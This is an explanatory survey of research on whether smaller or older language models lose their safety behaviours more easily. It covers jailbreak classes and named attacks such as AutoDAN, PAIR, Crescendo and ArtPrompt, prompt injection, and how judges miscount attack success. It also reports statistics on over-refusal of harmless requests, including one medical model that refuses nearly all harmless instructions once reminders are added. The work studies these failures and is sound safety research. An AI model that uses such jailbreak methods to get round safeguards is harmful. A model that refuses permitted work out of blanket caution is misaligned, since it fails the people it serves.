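# Are safety behaviours more fragile in smaller or older language models, and why?

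## Safety behaviours, model size and model age: what is being compared

A language model is a program that predicts text. Before releasing one as an assistant, developers usually train it to decline requests for help with crimes, avoid abusive language and follow the instructions of the company that deploys it. This training is imperfect, and many people suspect that it fails more easily in small or old models.

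Published results conflict on whether smaller models are easier to attack. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) recounts that the HarmBench study tested model families from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters and found no link between size and resistance to attack within a family, while work on smaller models has mostly found the small ones weaker. Among models trained on the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek, one attack succeeded more often as size rose, from about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. The conflict is partly real and partly a result of researchers counting different things as failure.

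### The behaviours

A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its grading model to use a typical rule for borderline replies. A reply that offers warnings or legal alternatives without the harmful content counts as a refusal, but one that voices concern and then provides the content does not.

Tests of toxic text avoidance look at what the model writes, whether or not the prompt asked for something harmful. For example, a test might give the model the opening of a sentence about an ethnic group and check whether it continues with abuse. The model can pass by declining or by continuing without abuse, so *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) sorted answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance.

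Adherence to the deployer's instructions matters when a company builds a product on a model. The company usually writes a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The prompt might restrict a bank's assistant to banking or tell it to keep a discount code secret. Adherence fails when a user persuades the model to break such a rule, or when the model is redirected by instructions in an email or web page it reads, which is called prompt injection.

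A model that refuses every request does no harm but is useless, so careful studies also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models (r = −0.032), so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety on its own. Airavata, an Indian model with 7 billion parameters, refused 40.70% of the benign prompts on one benchmark and still gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%.

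### How developers build a model

The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets the upper limit for a small language model at about 5 billion parameters, a size that a phone or laptop can run. The largest open models have a trillion or more.

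Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text and gains most of its knowledge and skill. All later training, including the part that teaches refusal, is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example prompts paired with the desired answers, some of which are refusals. In preference training, the developer supplies pairs of better and worse answers and shifts the model towards the better ones, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Some developers add adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks paired with the correct responses.

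Two further techniques matter most for small models. Distillation trains a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher, which takes much less computation than repeating the teacher's full training on the student. Quantisation saves memory by storing a finished model's weights at lower numerical precision. This rounds every weight slightly and requires no retraining.

A model's age here means the time since its release. An unaltered old model behaves as it did at release, but the attacks against it have changed since then, and it is now compared with newer models.

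### Three senses of "fragile"

A model may comply with a harmful request that is stated directly. It may refuse direct requests but comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get help that the model was trained to refuse. Or it may refuse in both cases until someone modifies it by further training or compression.

A model can respond safely to a harmful request asked plainly but fail when the same request is disguised. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. They sent each prompt plainly and then disguised it using twelve attacks, but excluded one attack from the results because of a limitation in their automated judge. Across the other eleven, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain prompts to 18.65% for disguised ones. Violent crime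 had the lowest share for plain prompts, 1.56%, and the largest increase under attack, to 16.67%.

Jailbreaks come in a few broad classes:

- Nonsense suffixes are strings of apparent gibberish that a search algorithm finds by testing many candidates against a model and adds to the end of a request.
- Fictional and role-play framings present the request as part of a story, or ask the model to speak as a character.
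- In rewriting attacks, a second language model rewords the request, often using the target's replies as feedback.
- Many-turn attacks begin with harmless conversation and approach the forbidden subject by steps.

Other attacks translate the request into a rare language or encode it, and their success depends heavily on which languages and codes the target model can read.

Losing safety behaviours after modification is mainly a problem for open-weight models, since their users hold the weights. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an expert assessment of AI risks, notes that the safeguards of such models are easier to remove. Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning can erode a model's safety even when the new training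 data are harmless.

### How researchers count failures

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge labels as having produced harmful content. The judge can be a person, but in large studies it is nearly always software: a search for stock refusal phrases, a classifier trained on labelled answers, or a general language model with written scoring instructions.

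An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Of the 50 Vicuna-7B answers that they reviewed, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

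Judges also make mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly. When Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels, it had passed 16.4% of the harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show what uneven errors do to a comparison. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

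expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same α of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one system scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. Plausible error rates can produce this gap. The judge could catch 76% of real successes and count 16% of failures as successes for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Small and large models write differently enough that a study comparing them should report the judge's errors separately for each.

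The number of attempts also affects the reported success rate. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per try, which grows to about 60% over 90 tries, so two studies can correctly report these different rates for the same model.

### Willing, able, and able to read the question

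An attacker who wants real help needs more than the absence of a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, hold that a model gives useful harmful information only when it is both willing and capable. Their scoring rule gives zero to any refusal and otherwise averages how specific and how convincing the answer is. It helps to add comprehension as a separate step, which gives a product of three probabilities:

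P(success) = P(understands the request) × P(does not refuse, given that it understands) × P(can answer usefully, given that it does not refuse)

Safety training acts mainly on the middle term. The first and third depend mostly on the model's ability. A model that falls short on either produces an unusable answer, one that neither refuses nor gives real help, and weak models often do this. The numbers in the following table are invented, and the last column is rounded.

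| Request | Model | Understands | Does not refuse | Answers usefully | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Small | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Direct | Large | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Disguised | Small | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Disguised | Large | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The small model gives harmful help about six times as often as the large one when the request is direct, but less than half as often when the request is disguised. It looks safer on the disguised request because it seldom understands it. When it does understand, it complies 80% of the time.

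Suppose the judge only searches for refusal phrases, and a model that misreads a request never uses one. The small model refuses the disguised request 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of the time, so its measured attack success rate is 94%. The large model refuses 0.95 × 0.65 = 62% of the time, so its rate is 38%. The small model again looks more vulnerable than the large one, although the answers are the same as before.

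Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found something close to the first reversal in *Jailbroken*, an early study of real models. They labelled answers by hand and marked replies that missed the point of the request as "unclear". One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of their test requests against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 75% against the more capable GPT-4. The order reversed when the requests were in Base64, a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. That attack succeeded 34% of the time against GPT-4 and 3% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 91% of the replies were unclear. Maple and colleagues suspect that the same effect explains the low success of encoding attacks in their own benchmark.

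One remedy is to test each model only on requests that it refused before the attack. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* so that a later failure would reflect weak robustness and not weak ability. However, each model is then tested on its own set of requests, and a small model's failures on direct requests are not counted.

### Three candidate causes

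Safety behaviours may be more fragile in small models because those models are less capable. A small model might not recognise a harmful purpose behind unfamiliar wording, or might not draw a general rule from its safety examples. If so, larger models trained with the same recipe should be less fragile, and a recent small model that matches an old large one in ability should be roughly as safe. Consistent with this, Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial training examples to become more robust, though they needed more computation. But Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because attackers can use new skills, such as reading encoded text, that safety training may never have covered.

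The training recipe is the post-training a model receives, including its stages, their order and the data used. If safety depends mainly on the recipe, models of equal size from different developers should differ widely, models of different sizes in the same family should behave alike, and a new recipe should change a model's safety even when its size stays the same. Consistent with this, Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance varied less within the Llama and Qwen families than between them. A recipe can also cover too little. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as using much less data than the training that builds a model's abilities, and as generalising less far.

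Alignment investment is how much effort a developer puts into safety: how many attacks it collects, how long it tests, and how many rounds of repair it pays for. If this explanation is right, flagship models should be safer than the same developer's cheaper models, and newer releases should be safer only where the developer kept spending on safety. A small model that received as much safety work as a flagship should close much of the gap. Recipe and investment overlap, since a thorough recipe costs money. The cleanest way to tell them apart is to repeat one recipe with more safety data and see whether fragility falls.

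Any effect of a model's age on its safety behaviours can be explained by other differences between older and newer models. An older model may have had a weaker training recipe or fewer resources devoted to safety, or it may belong to a less capable generation. It may also face attacks that appeared after its release, which a newer model may have been trained on.

### Why public models mix the causes together

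Released models of different sizes can also differ in how they were trained, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba put its flagship models through four stages of post-training and built the small ones by distillation, which took a tenth of the GPU hours. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says the same method reduced the cost and effort of producing a later set of small models. A small Qwen3 model therefore differs from a flagship in training method and computing budget as well as size.

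The MLCommons benchmark has the same difficulty when comparing models across developers. Under attack, its three smaller models lost an average of about 21 percentage points of safety, while the average loss for the five larger ones was near zero. But Google is the only developer with a model in both groups, and its two models belong to different generations, Gemma 3n and Gemma 4. One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, was also used to help generate and select the attacks, which may have inflated its loss. Maple and colleagues seem right to call the size difference preliminary.

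Chance also affects these comparisons. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that models trained the same way were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, in experiments that included models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Comparing one small model with one large model on a few dozen prompts therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of size.

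Regression can separate some of these factors. Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot and fitted a regression to 45 open-weight ones. Larger size and later release each predicted fewer violations when the other was held constant, and the differences between model families nearly disappeared. They treat the finding about families as suggestive because the analysis included only four. Their regression also had no variable for post-training or for money spent on safety, so if a developer improved its post-training every year, the improvement would appear as an effect of release date.

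## Surveys of small models under attack

Most jailbreak benchmarks concentrate on models with 7 billion parameters or more. Wang and colleagues counted only four models below 5 billion parameters across four well-known benchmarks. Their own survey covers 59 models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, released between April 2023 and April 2025. They also tested two larger models, Qwen3-14B and StableLM-2-12B, for comparison.

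Each model received 70 harmful questions, five from each of 14 risk categories, in twelve forms. One form was the direct request. Five others used nonsense suffixes, which a search had found using the model's own weights. The remaining six were:

- HumanJailbreaks, a set of ready-made templates that users had shared online.
- PAP, which rewords the question using persuasion techniques.
- PAIR, a rewriting attack that responds to the target's replies.
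- AutoDAN, which starts from hand-written jailbreaks and improves them with a genetic algorithm.
- SimpleAdaptive, a long template followed by a suffix tuned to the target model.
- Crescendo, a many-turn attack.

Wang and colleagues switched off random sampling, so each model gave its most likely answer. A classifier from the HarmBench study then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

The average attack success rate across the twelve forms was above 40% for 61.0% of the small models. Even without any disguise, 22 of the models (37.3%) complied with more than half of the direct requests. All but one of those 22 belong to nine weaker families, including TinyLlama, SmolLM, StableLM and H2O-Danube. The six stronger families are Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, MiniCPM and a distilled DeepSeek model, most of them from large companies. Both groups contain models from under 500 million to about 4 billion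 parameters, so whether a model is in the weaker or stronger group is more closely related to its developer than to its size.

Two cases from the survey seem to conflict on whether smaller models are more fragile. The two 1.6-billion-parameter versions of StableLM-2 complied with 76% and 61% of direct requests, while the 12-billion version complied with only 19%. But Google's Gemma-3-270M, one of the smallest models tested, had the lowest average of all, 20.1%.

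StableLM-2-12B lost its advantage against the more elaborate attacks. AutoDAN succeeded against it 86% of the time, compared with 66% and 74% for the small versions. Gemma-3-270M refused most direct requests, complying with 13%, but its average is so low partly because AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive never worked on it. Those two attacks succeeded 87% and 93% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter version. Most of the suffix attacks worked slightly better on the 270-million-parameter model.

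### A second survey with lower failure rates

Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, found that most small models refused direct harmful requests about as reliably as larger ones. They tested 13 models of up to 4 billion parameters and three of 7 to 8 billion, using five published sets of harmful questions. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 0.8% of direct requests and Llama-3.2-1B with 2.0%, compared with 5.9% for Llama 3 8B. The exceptions among the small models were TinyLlama (63.8%), MobileLLaMA (30.8%) and MobiLlama (21.0%).

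Jailbreaks narrowed these differences. Yi and colleagues used five jailbreaks: a suffix search called GCG, AutoDAN, a nested fictional scenario called DeepInception, translation into other languages, and ArtPrompt, which draws the forbidden word in typed characters. The jailbreaks' average success rate across the 13 small models was 31%, up from 13% for direct requests.

They report that larger models are slightly safer on direct requests and more clearly safer under attack, but their figures only weakly support the second claim. Attacks succeeded less often against Llama 2 7B (22% on average) and Llama 3 8B (21%) than against the typical small model. Among the small models, however, the average success rate was 29.5% for the seven with up to 1.5 billion parameters and 32.9% for the six larger ones. The rate also rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 34% at 0.5 billion parameters to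 50% at 3 billion, and in Llama 3.2, from 7% at 1 billion to 24% at 3 billion.

The choice of models explains much of the difference between the two surveys' headline results. The nine weaker families account for 30 of Wang and colleagues' 59 models, including seven versions of TinyLlama, but only three of the 13 in the other survey. A result such as "37.3% of small models" therefore depends on which models were sampled, and is weak evidence about the ones that people use most.

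The choice of models cannot explain why the same model scored differently. The table shows the percentage of direct requests each model complied with. The last column comes from *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, which tested twelve models of many sizes on 400 direct requests and on the same requests inside published jailbreak templates.

| Model | Wang and colleagues | Yi and colleagues | *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* |
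|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.4 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.1 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.9 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.0 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| MiniCPM-2B | 18.6 | 7.6 | not tested |
| MobiLlama-1B | 64.3 | 21.0 | not tested |

One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues' questions include categories such as financial advice, legal opinions and political lobbying, which a developer may never have trained a model to refuse. This cannot be the whole explanation, because DAN, one of the five question sets in the other survey, covers much the same categories, and Llama-3.2-1B complied with only 5.4% of its questions.

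The judges probably account for much of the rest. Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to flag unsafe content. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the model did what the question asked. Llama Guard 3 could rate a page of ordinary investment tips as safe, while the HarmBench classifier could count the same page as compliance. Neither team scored its answers with the other's judge, so the size of this effect is unknown.

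The attacks also varied between the surveys, even when they had the same name. Wang and colleagues found the smaller Llama model easier to attack with AutoDAN, which succeeded 30% of the time against Llama-3.2-1B and 10% against Llama-3.2-3B. Yi and colleagues found the opposite, with success rates of 5% against the 1B model and 58% against the 3B model.

Small differences within one survey deserve little weight either. With 70 questions, a rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points. The two Llama models in the first column of the table differ by four questions. The estimates for single risk categories are even less precise, since each rests on five questions. The average success rate for hate speech, for example, was 30%, with an interval from 11% to 50%. The broad pattern is better supported, because the weak families remained weak when Wang and colleagues repeated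 the direct requests with five other question sets.

### Which traits go with failure

Wang and colleagues also checked which properties of a model predict its failures. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models. It is +1 when the orderings match, −1 when one reverses the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. A negative correlation below means that models with more of the property were harder to attack. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for 65 tests.

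| Trait | Direct request | Crescendo | SimpleAdaptive | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −0.21 | +0.41* | +0.50* | +0.11 |
| Amount of training text | −0.49* | +0.14 | +0.15 | −0.24 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.71* | +0.54* | +0.55* | −0.33 |
| Reasoning (ARC-C) | −0.45* | +0.59* | +0.42* | −0.09 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | −0.12 | +0.29 | +0.50* | −0.17 |

The rest of the row shows that the correlation of +0.11 between size and average success combines opposite effects, so it doesn't mean that size makes no difference. Larger models tended to do slightly but not significantly better on direct requests, and clearly worse against Crescendo and SimpleAdaptive. The average depends on the mix of attacks, and a survey with more multi-turn attacks and fewer suffix attacks would have made larger models look worse.

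The two effects separate more sharply when models are compared by general knowledge. Models with high scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, were much more likely to refuse a direct request, but multi-turn attacks on them were also much more likely to succeed. This fits the division of an attack's success into understanding the request, not refusing it and answering usefully. Almost any model can understand a direct request, so the outcome depends mostly on whether it refuses. Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, requires the model to follow an argument across several turns, which many small models cannot do.

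SmolLM2-1.7B complied with fewer direct requests than the smaller SmolLM2-360M (44% against 53%), but with more requests when they were delivered through the AutoDAN jailbreak (61% against 34%).

The amount of text a model can take in also matters. Microsoft released Phi-3-mini in two versions, one that can take in about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and one that can take in 128,000. AutoDAN, an attack that uses long prompts, succeeded 17% of the time against the first version and 33% against the second.

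These correlations do not establish causes. Models with more training text and higher exam scores often come from richer developers, who can also spend more on safety. The survey lists the training data as unknown for nearly half of the models, including all the Qwen, Gemma and Llama 3.2 models, and developers rarely publish their full safety training methods. The correlation of −0.71 with general knowledge could therefore reflect the models' ability, their safety training or their developers' spending.

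The significance tests also somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence, because they treat closely related models as independent observations. Twelve of the models are Qwen releases and seven are versions of TinyLlama. The exam scores come from papers and model cards, and some are missing. At least one is doubtful, since SmolLM2-1.7B is listed with an MMLU score of 19.3, which is below the 25 expected from guessing and well below the 32.8 listed for a smaller model in the same family.

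Wang and colleagues conclude that training details matter more than size. They rely on the correlations and on comparisons of related models that differ in preference training, distillation or quantisation. These comparisons isolate single causes better than a survey can.

### Resistance from losing the thread

Some of the weakest models in both surveys look strong against complicated attacks. One version of TinyLlama complied with 73% of direct requests but with only 1% of those sent through AutoDAN. The two MobiLlama models complied with 53% and 64% of direct requests, but Crescendo succeeded against them only 1% and 9% of the time.

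Wang and colleagues suspected that these models were failing to follow the attack. To check, they had another language model rate each answer's relevance to the harmful goal from 1 to 3. The families that had seemed most resistant to complex attacks had the lowest relevance scores and the largest drop in relevance between direct requests and attacks.

A refusal might also get a low relevance score, so the ratings alone do not prove that the models were confused. But these models seldom refuse harmful requests stated directly, so it seems unlikely that they recognised the harm only when it was disguised.

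The models' responses support the same explanation. Yi and colleagues examined what TinyLlama, MobileLLaMA and MobiLlama wrote under attack and found few proper refusals. The models tended to produce meaningless phrases unrelated to the prompt, which the judge classified as harmless. ArtPrompt, for example, succeeded against TinyLlama only 9% of the time, apparently because the model could not recognise the word drawn in ASCII art.

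Translation produced a similar result. Wang and colleagues translated their questions into six languages, from Chinese and Italian to Bengali and Swahili. Models that officially support only English generally complied less often in the rarer languages, probably because they could not write coherently in them.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* measured how often models gave unusable answers to disguised requests, meaning replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance. These made up 31.1% of the replies from Qwen2.5-0.5B and 24.7% from Llama-3.2-1B, but 0.6% from Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro.

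Confusion did little to protect those small models. The study used fixed attack templates, many simple enough for a small model to follow, and they succeeded against Qwen2.5-0.5B 70.8% of the time. The judge counted some garbled replies with harmful fragments as successes. Subtracting every unusable reply from the successes, the largest possible correction, still leaves a success rate of 39.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 11.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

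### What the harmful answers are worth

Successful attacks on small models often produce poor answers. Wang and colleagues measured how often these answers repeated three-word sequences. In most of the weaker families, more than 40% of the sequences were repeats, and in Dolly, a model from 2023, about 80% were. In the two larger models, fewer than 5% were. When a TinyLlama model complied with a request for ways to injure someone, it repeated one generic phrase and gave none of the detail an attacker would want.

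Automatic measures of fluency can miss repetitive writing. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and low perplexity usually indicates natural writing. But repetitive text is also highly predictable, so Dolly scored well. Two other small models, Llama 3.2 and the distilled DeepSeek model, gave readable and varied harmful answers.

Attack success rates therefore overstate the danger of some small models, by an amount that depends on the type of harm. A person who needs working technical instructions gains little from a model that cannot produce them, but even a weak model can write an abusive message or a false rumour, because neither takes expertise. The protection that comes from low capability is also likely to be temporary, because if a developer makes its next small model more capable without improving its refusals, the harmful answers will improve too.

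Poor writing also makes the success rates less reliable. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* compared its automated judge with a human reviewer on about 80 replies per model, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Across the twelve models, it fell almost linearly as attack success rose (r = −0.96), so the judge was least reliable on the models that appeared most vulnerable.

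The HarmBench classifier used in the larger survey agrees with human judgments about 93% of the time, but HarmBench tested only models with 7 billion parameters or more. The classifier could be less accurate on the garbled text of a much smaller model.

The direction of such errors is hard to predict. Nguyen and colleagues scored 150 cases of the DeepInception attack on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier trained on human preferences counted no successes, while a language model following detailed scoring instructions counted 56. But with translated requests, the classifier counted 94 successes and the language model only 4.

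Both surveys also recorded only each model's most likely answer, which can miss failures that appear when someone asks again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 direct requests to Llama 2 7B using random sampling. The model refused all 50 when asked once. After 100 tries at each request, their stricter judge found a harmful answer to half of them, although picking the worst of 100 answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

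### Newer small models

The newest models in Wang and colleagues' survey, from spring 2025, had mixed results. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini had an average attack success rate of 27.5%, among the lowest in the survey. The three small Qwen3 models ranged from 40.5% to 50.4%.

Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested ten open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They first sent each model 94 prompts, many of which told it to ignore its instructions or take on an unrestricted role. The four models below 2 billion parameters failed on 31% to 71% of the prompts, with Qwen3-1.7B failing most often. The six models of 3 billion or more, including Qwen3-4B, never failed. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that size alone does not explain safety, although a cutoff at 2 billion parameters separates the models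 that failed from those that did not.

The zeros are doubtful, however, because Phi-3 and Mistral 7B often returned nothing, and the study counted an empty reply as safe. In a second test, with 73 longer jailbreaks and six of the models, the order of the two Llama models reversed. Llama-3.2-3B, which had not failed once in the first test, produced harmful content in 36 of the 52 replies it completed, compared with 7 of 42 for Llama-3.2-1B. Many other runs timed out. Qwen3-4B again had no recorded failures, but it did not complete a single reply.

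## Surveys across sizes, developers and release dates

Surveys of small models cannot show whether much larger models are safer. Nakao and Takemoto surveyed 72 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 685 billion parameters, released between January 2024 and April 2026. Of these, 46 are open-weight and 26 are proprietary, meaning the developer keeps the weights private and sells access to the model.

Each model controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room. It chose among 11 skills, such as moving to an object or picking it up, and wrote its commands in JSON, a structured data format. The 270 harmful instructions were direct requests, 30 in each of nine categories. One was to push a patient out of bed, and another was to ignore an emergency alarm. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged each reply and recorded a violation if the reply broke any of the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics.

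The average violation rate was 54.4%, and individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Newer models tended to have lower violation rates. The rank correlation between violation rate and release date was −0.612 across all 72 models, −0.403 among the proprietary models and −0.463 among the open-weight models. Larger models also tended to have lower violation rates, but the correlation was weaker (−0.357 among the open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public).

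Model families also differed widely. Average violation rates were 13.5% for Anthropic's Claude, 28.0% for Google's Gemini and 36.9% for OpenAI's GPT models. The open-weight families did worse, at 63.4% for Alibaba's Qwen, 64.4% for Google's Gemma and 80.7% for Meta's Llama.

### Separating size, date and family

These correlations overlap, because a family can look bad simply by having small or old models in the sample. Nakao and Takemoto therefore fitted a mixed-effects regression to 45 open-weight models. It predicts each model's violation rate, in percent, from a sum:

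violation rate = 69.2 − 10.5 × size − 13.0 × date + family + error

Size and date are measured in standard deviations from the average. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the models spread. Size is on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters counts as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. The predicted rate is 69.2% for a model of average size and date, and 69.2 − 10.5 − 13.0 = 45.7% for a model one standard deviation larger and one standard deviation newer.

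Both effects are clearly different from zero, with 95% intervals of 5.5 to 15.4 points for size and 8.5 to 17.6 points for release date. But the error term has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a single model's size and release date are a poor guide to how it will behave.

The family term gives each family its own baseline, and the regression estimates how much those baselines vary. The estimate was zero, meaning that after adjusting for size and date, the families differed no more than the ordinary scatter among models would produce.

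This is weak evidence that families don't matter, because the regression included only four (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Microsoft's Phi). Even if their baselines were known exactly, a 95% interval for the spread among families in general would run from just over half the estimate to nearly four times it. With noisy baselines, the estimate can easily be zero even when families differ.

Model family is also correlated with release date. Meta released all the Llama versions in the sample during 2024, while the newest Qwen and Gemma models date from 2026. If Meta's training recipe made its models unusually compliant, much of that effect could appear in the regression as an effect of age. The 45 models also aren't independent, since 14 of the open-weight models are medical versions of others in the sample, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals indicate.

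### An audit that points to the developer

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and concluded that post-training shapes safety more than size does. Their best evidence is the wide variation among models of similar size, which size cannot explain. Sixteen of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the share of harmful prompts they answered unsafely on the OR-Bench benchmark ranged from zero for Falcon3-7B and Gemma-2-9B to almost 30% for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

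Their own OR-Bench figures only partly support their claim that safety behaviour is stable within a family. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts each model refused and the percentage of harmful prompts it answered unsafely.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.38 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.67 | 0.46 |
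| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.26 | 4.36 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.85 | 4.30 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The Llama models went from cautious to permissive. The largest and newest one almost never refuses a harmless prompt, but it gives more unsafe answers than the older 7- and 8-billion-parameter versions. The Qwen models became safer without refusing many more harmless prompts. Because OR-Bench has only 655 harmful prompts, the two highest rates in the last column have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, but the changes in both families are larger.

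Al Hasan and Biswas tested the stability claim with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between model families with the differences within them. The differences between families were not statistically significant for over-refusal (p = 0.07) or harmful compliance (p = 0.14). The test used only three Llama and three Qwen models on hate-speech prompts, so it had little power. It also could not detect an effect of size, because all six models had 7 to 8 billion parameters.

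### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly address different questions. The audit held model size nearly constant and varied the developer, including small organisations with little experience of safety training. The hospital survey covered a wide range of model sizes and release dates, but its regression included only model families from four of the world's largest technology companies, which may differ less from each other than from the makers of Airavata or Jais. Safety could differ sharply between developers at any given model size, and larger and newer models could still be safer on average.

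Llama was the worst family in the hospital test, where all 17 of its models had violation rates above 60%, but one of the safest in the audit. Both samples include Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so the difference must come largely from the tests. The audit collected ordinary written replies, whereas the hospital test required models to issue robot commands in JSON. Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier findings that refusals learned in conversation carry over poorly to structured output. That is a plausible explanation, although neither study gave models the same requests in both formats.

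The choice of judge also makes the audit's harmful-compliance figures less certain. Its two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356), mostly because they treated partial disclaimers and indirect help differently. One author reviewed 50 answers on which the judges disagreed, and reported siding with one judge in 47 cases and with the other in 41. These counts cannot both be right, because they add up to 88 and the author could side with only one judge on each answer.

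### Why over-refusal has to be counted

Nakao and Takemoto checked whether models with few violations were refusing everything. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each harmful instruction as a harmless one of similar length and structure, then measured how often the models refused the harmless versions.

Llama-3.2-3B refused 57.0% of the harmless instructions, the highest rate of any model. Like every other Llama model, it also had a violation rate above 60% on the harmful ones. It therefore refused harmless instructions more often than it avoided violations on harmful ones. This suggests that its refusals had little to do with harm, though on their own they might have looked like caution.

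Larger models over-refuse too. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3% of the harmless instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%, compared with an average of 11.9%. On a different set of harmless prompts, *FalseReject* (2025) found that Llama-3.2-1B complied with 78.4% and the much larger Llama-3.1-405B with 56.3%.

Across all 72 hospital models, over-refusal had almost no correlation with violations (−0.099), much as in the audit. The correlation was strongly negative within the Claude and Gemini families (−0.893 and −0.821), though each figure is based on seven models. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that safer models tended to over-refuse more, in a survey of more than 120 models.

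One way to reconcile these results is to separate skill from caution. A model that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones complies with fewer harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones, whereas a model that is only more cautious complies with fewer harmful requests but refuses more harmless ones. Models from the same developer may differ mainly in caution, which produces a trade-off between the two errors. A mixed sample also contains large differences in skill, which can hide that trade-off.

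Prompting a weak model to be careful may make it more cautious without making it much safer. Nakao and Takemoto added reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%, and the average rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, refused 7.0% of harmless instructions without the reminders and 96.3% with them.

### Other benchmarks on size and date

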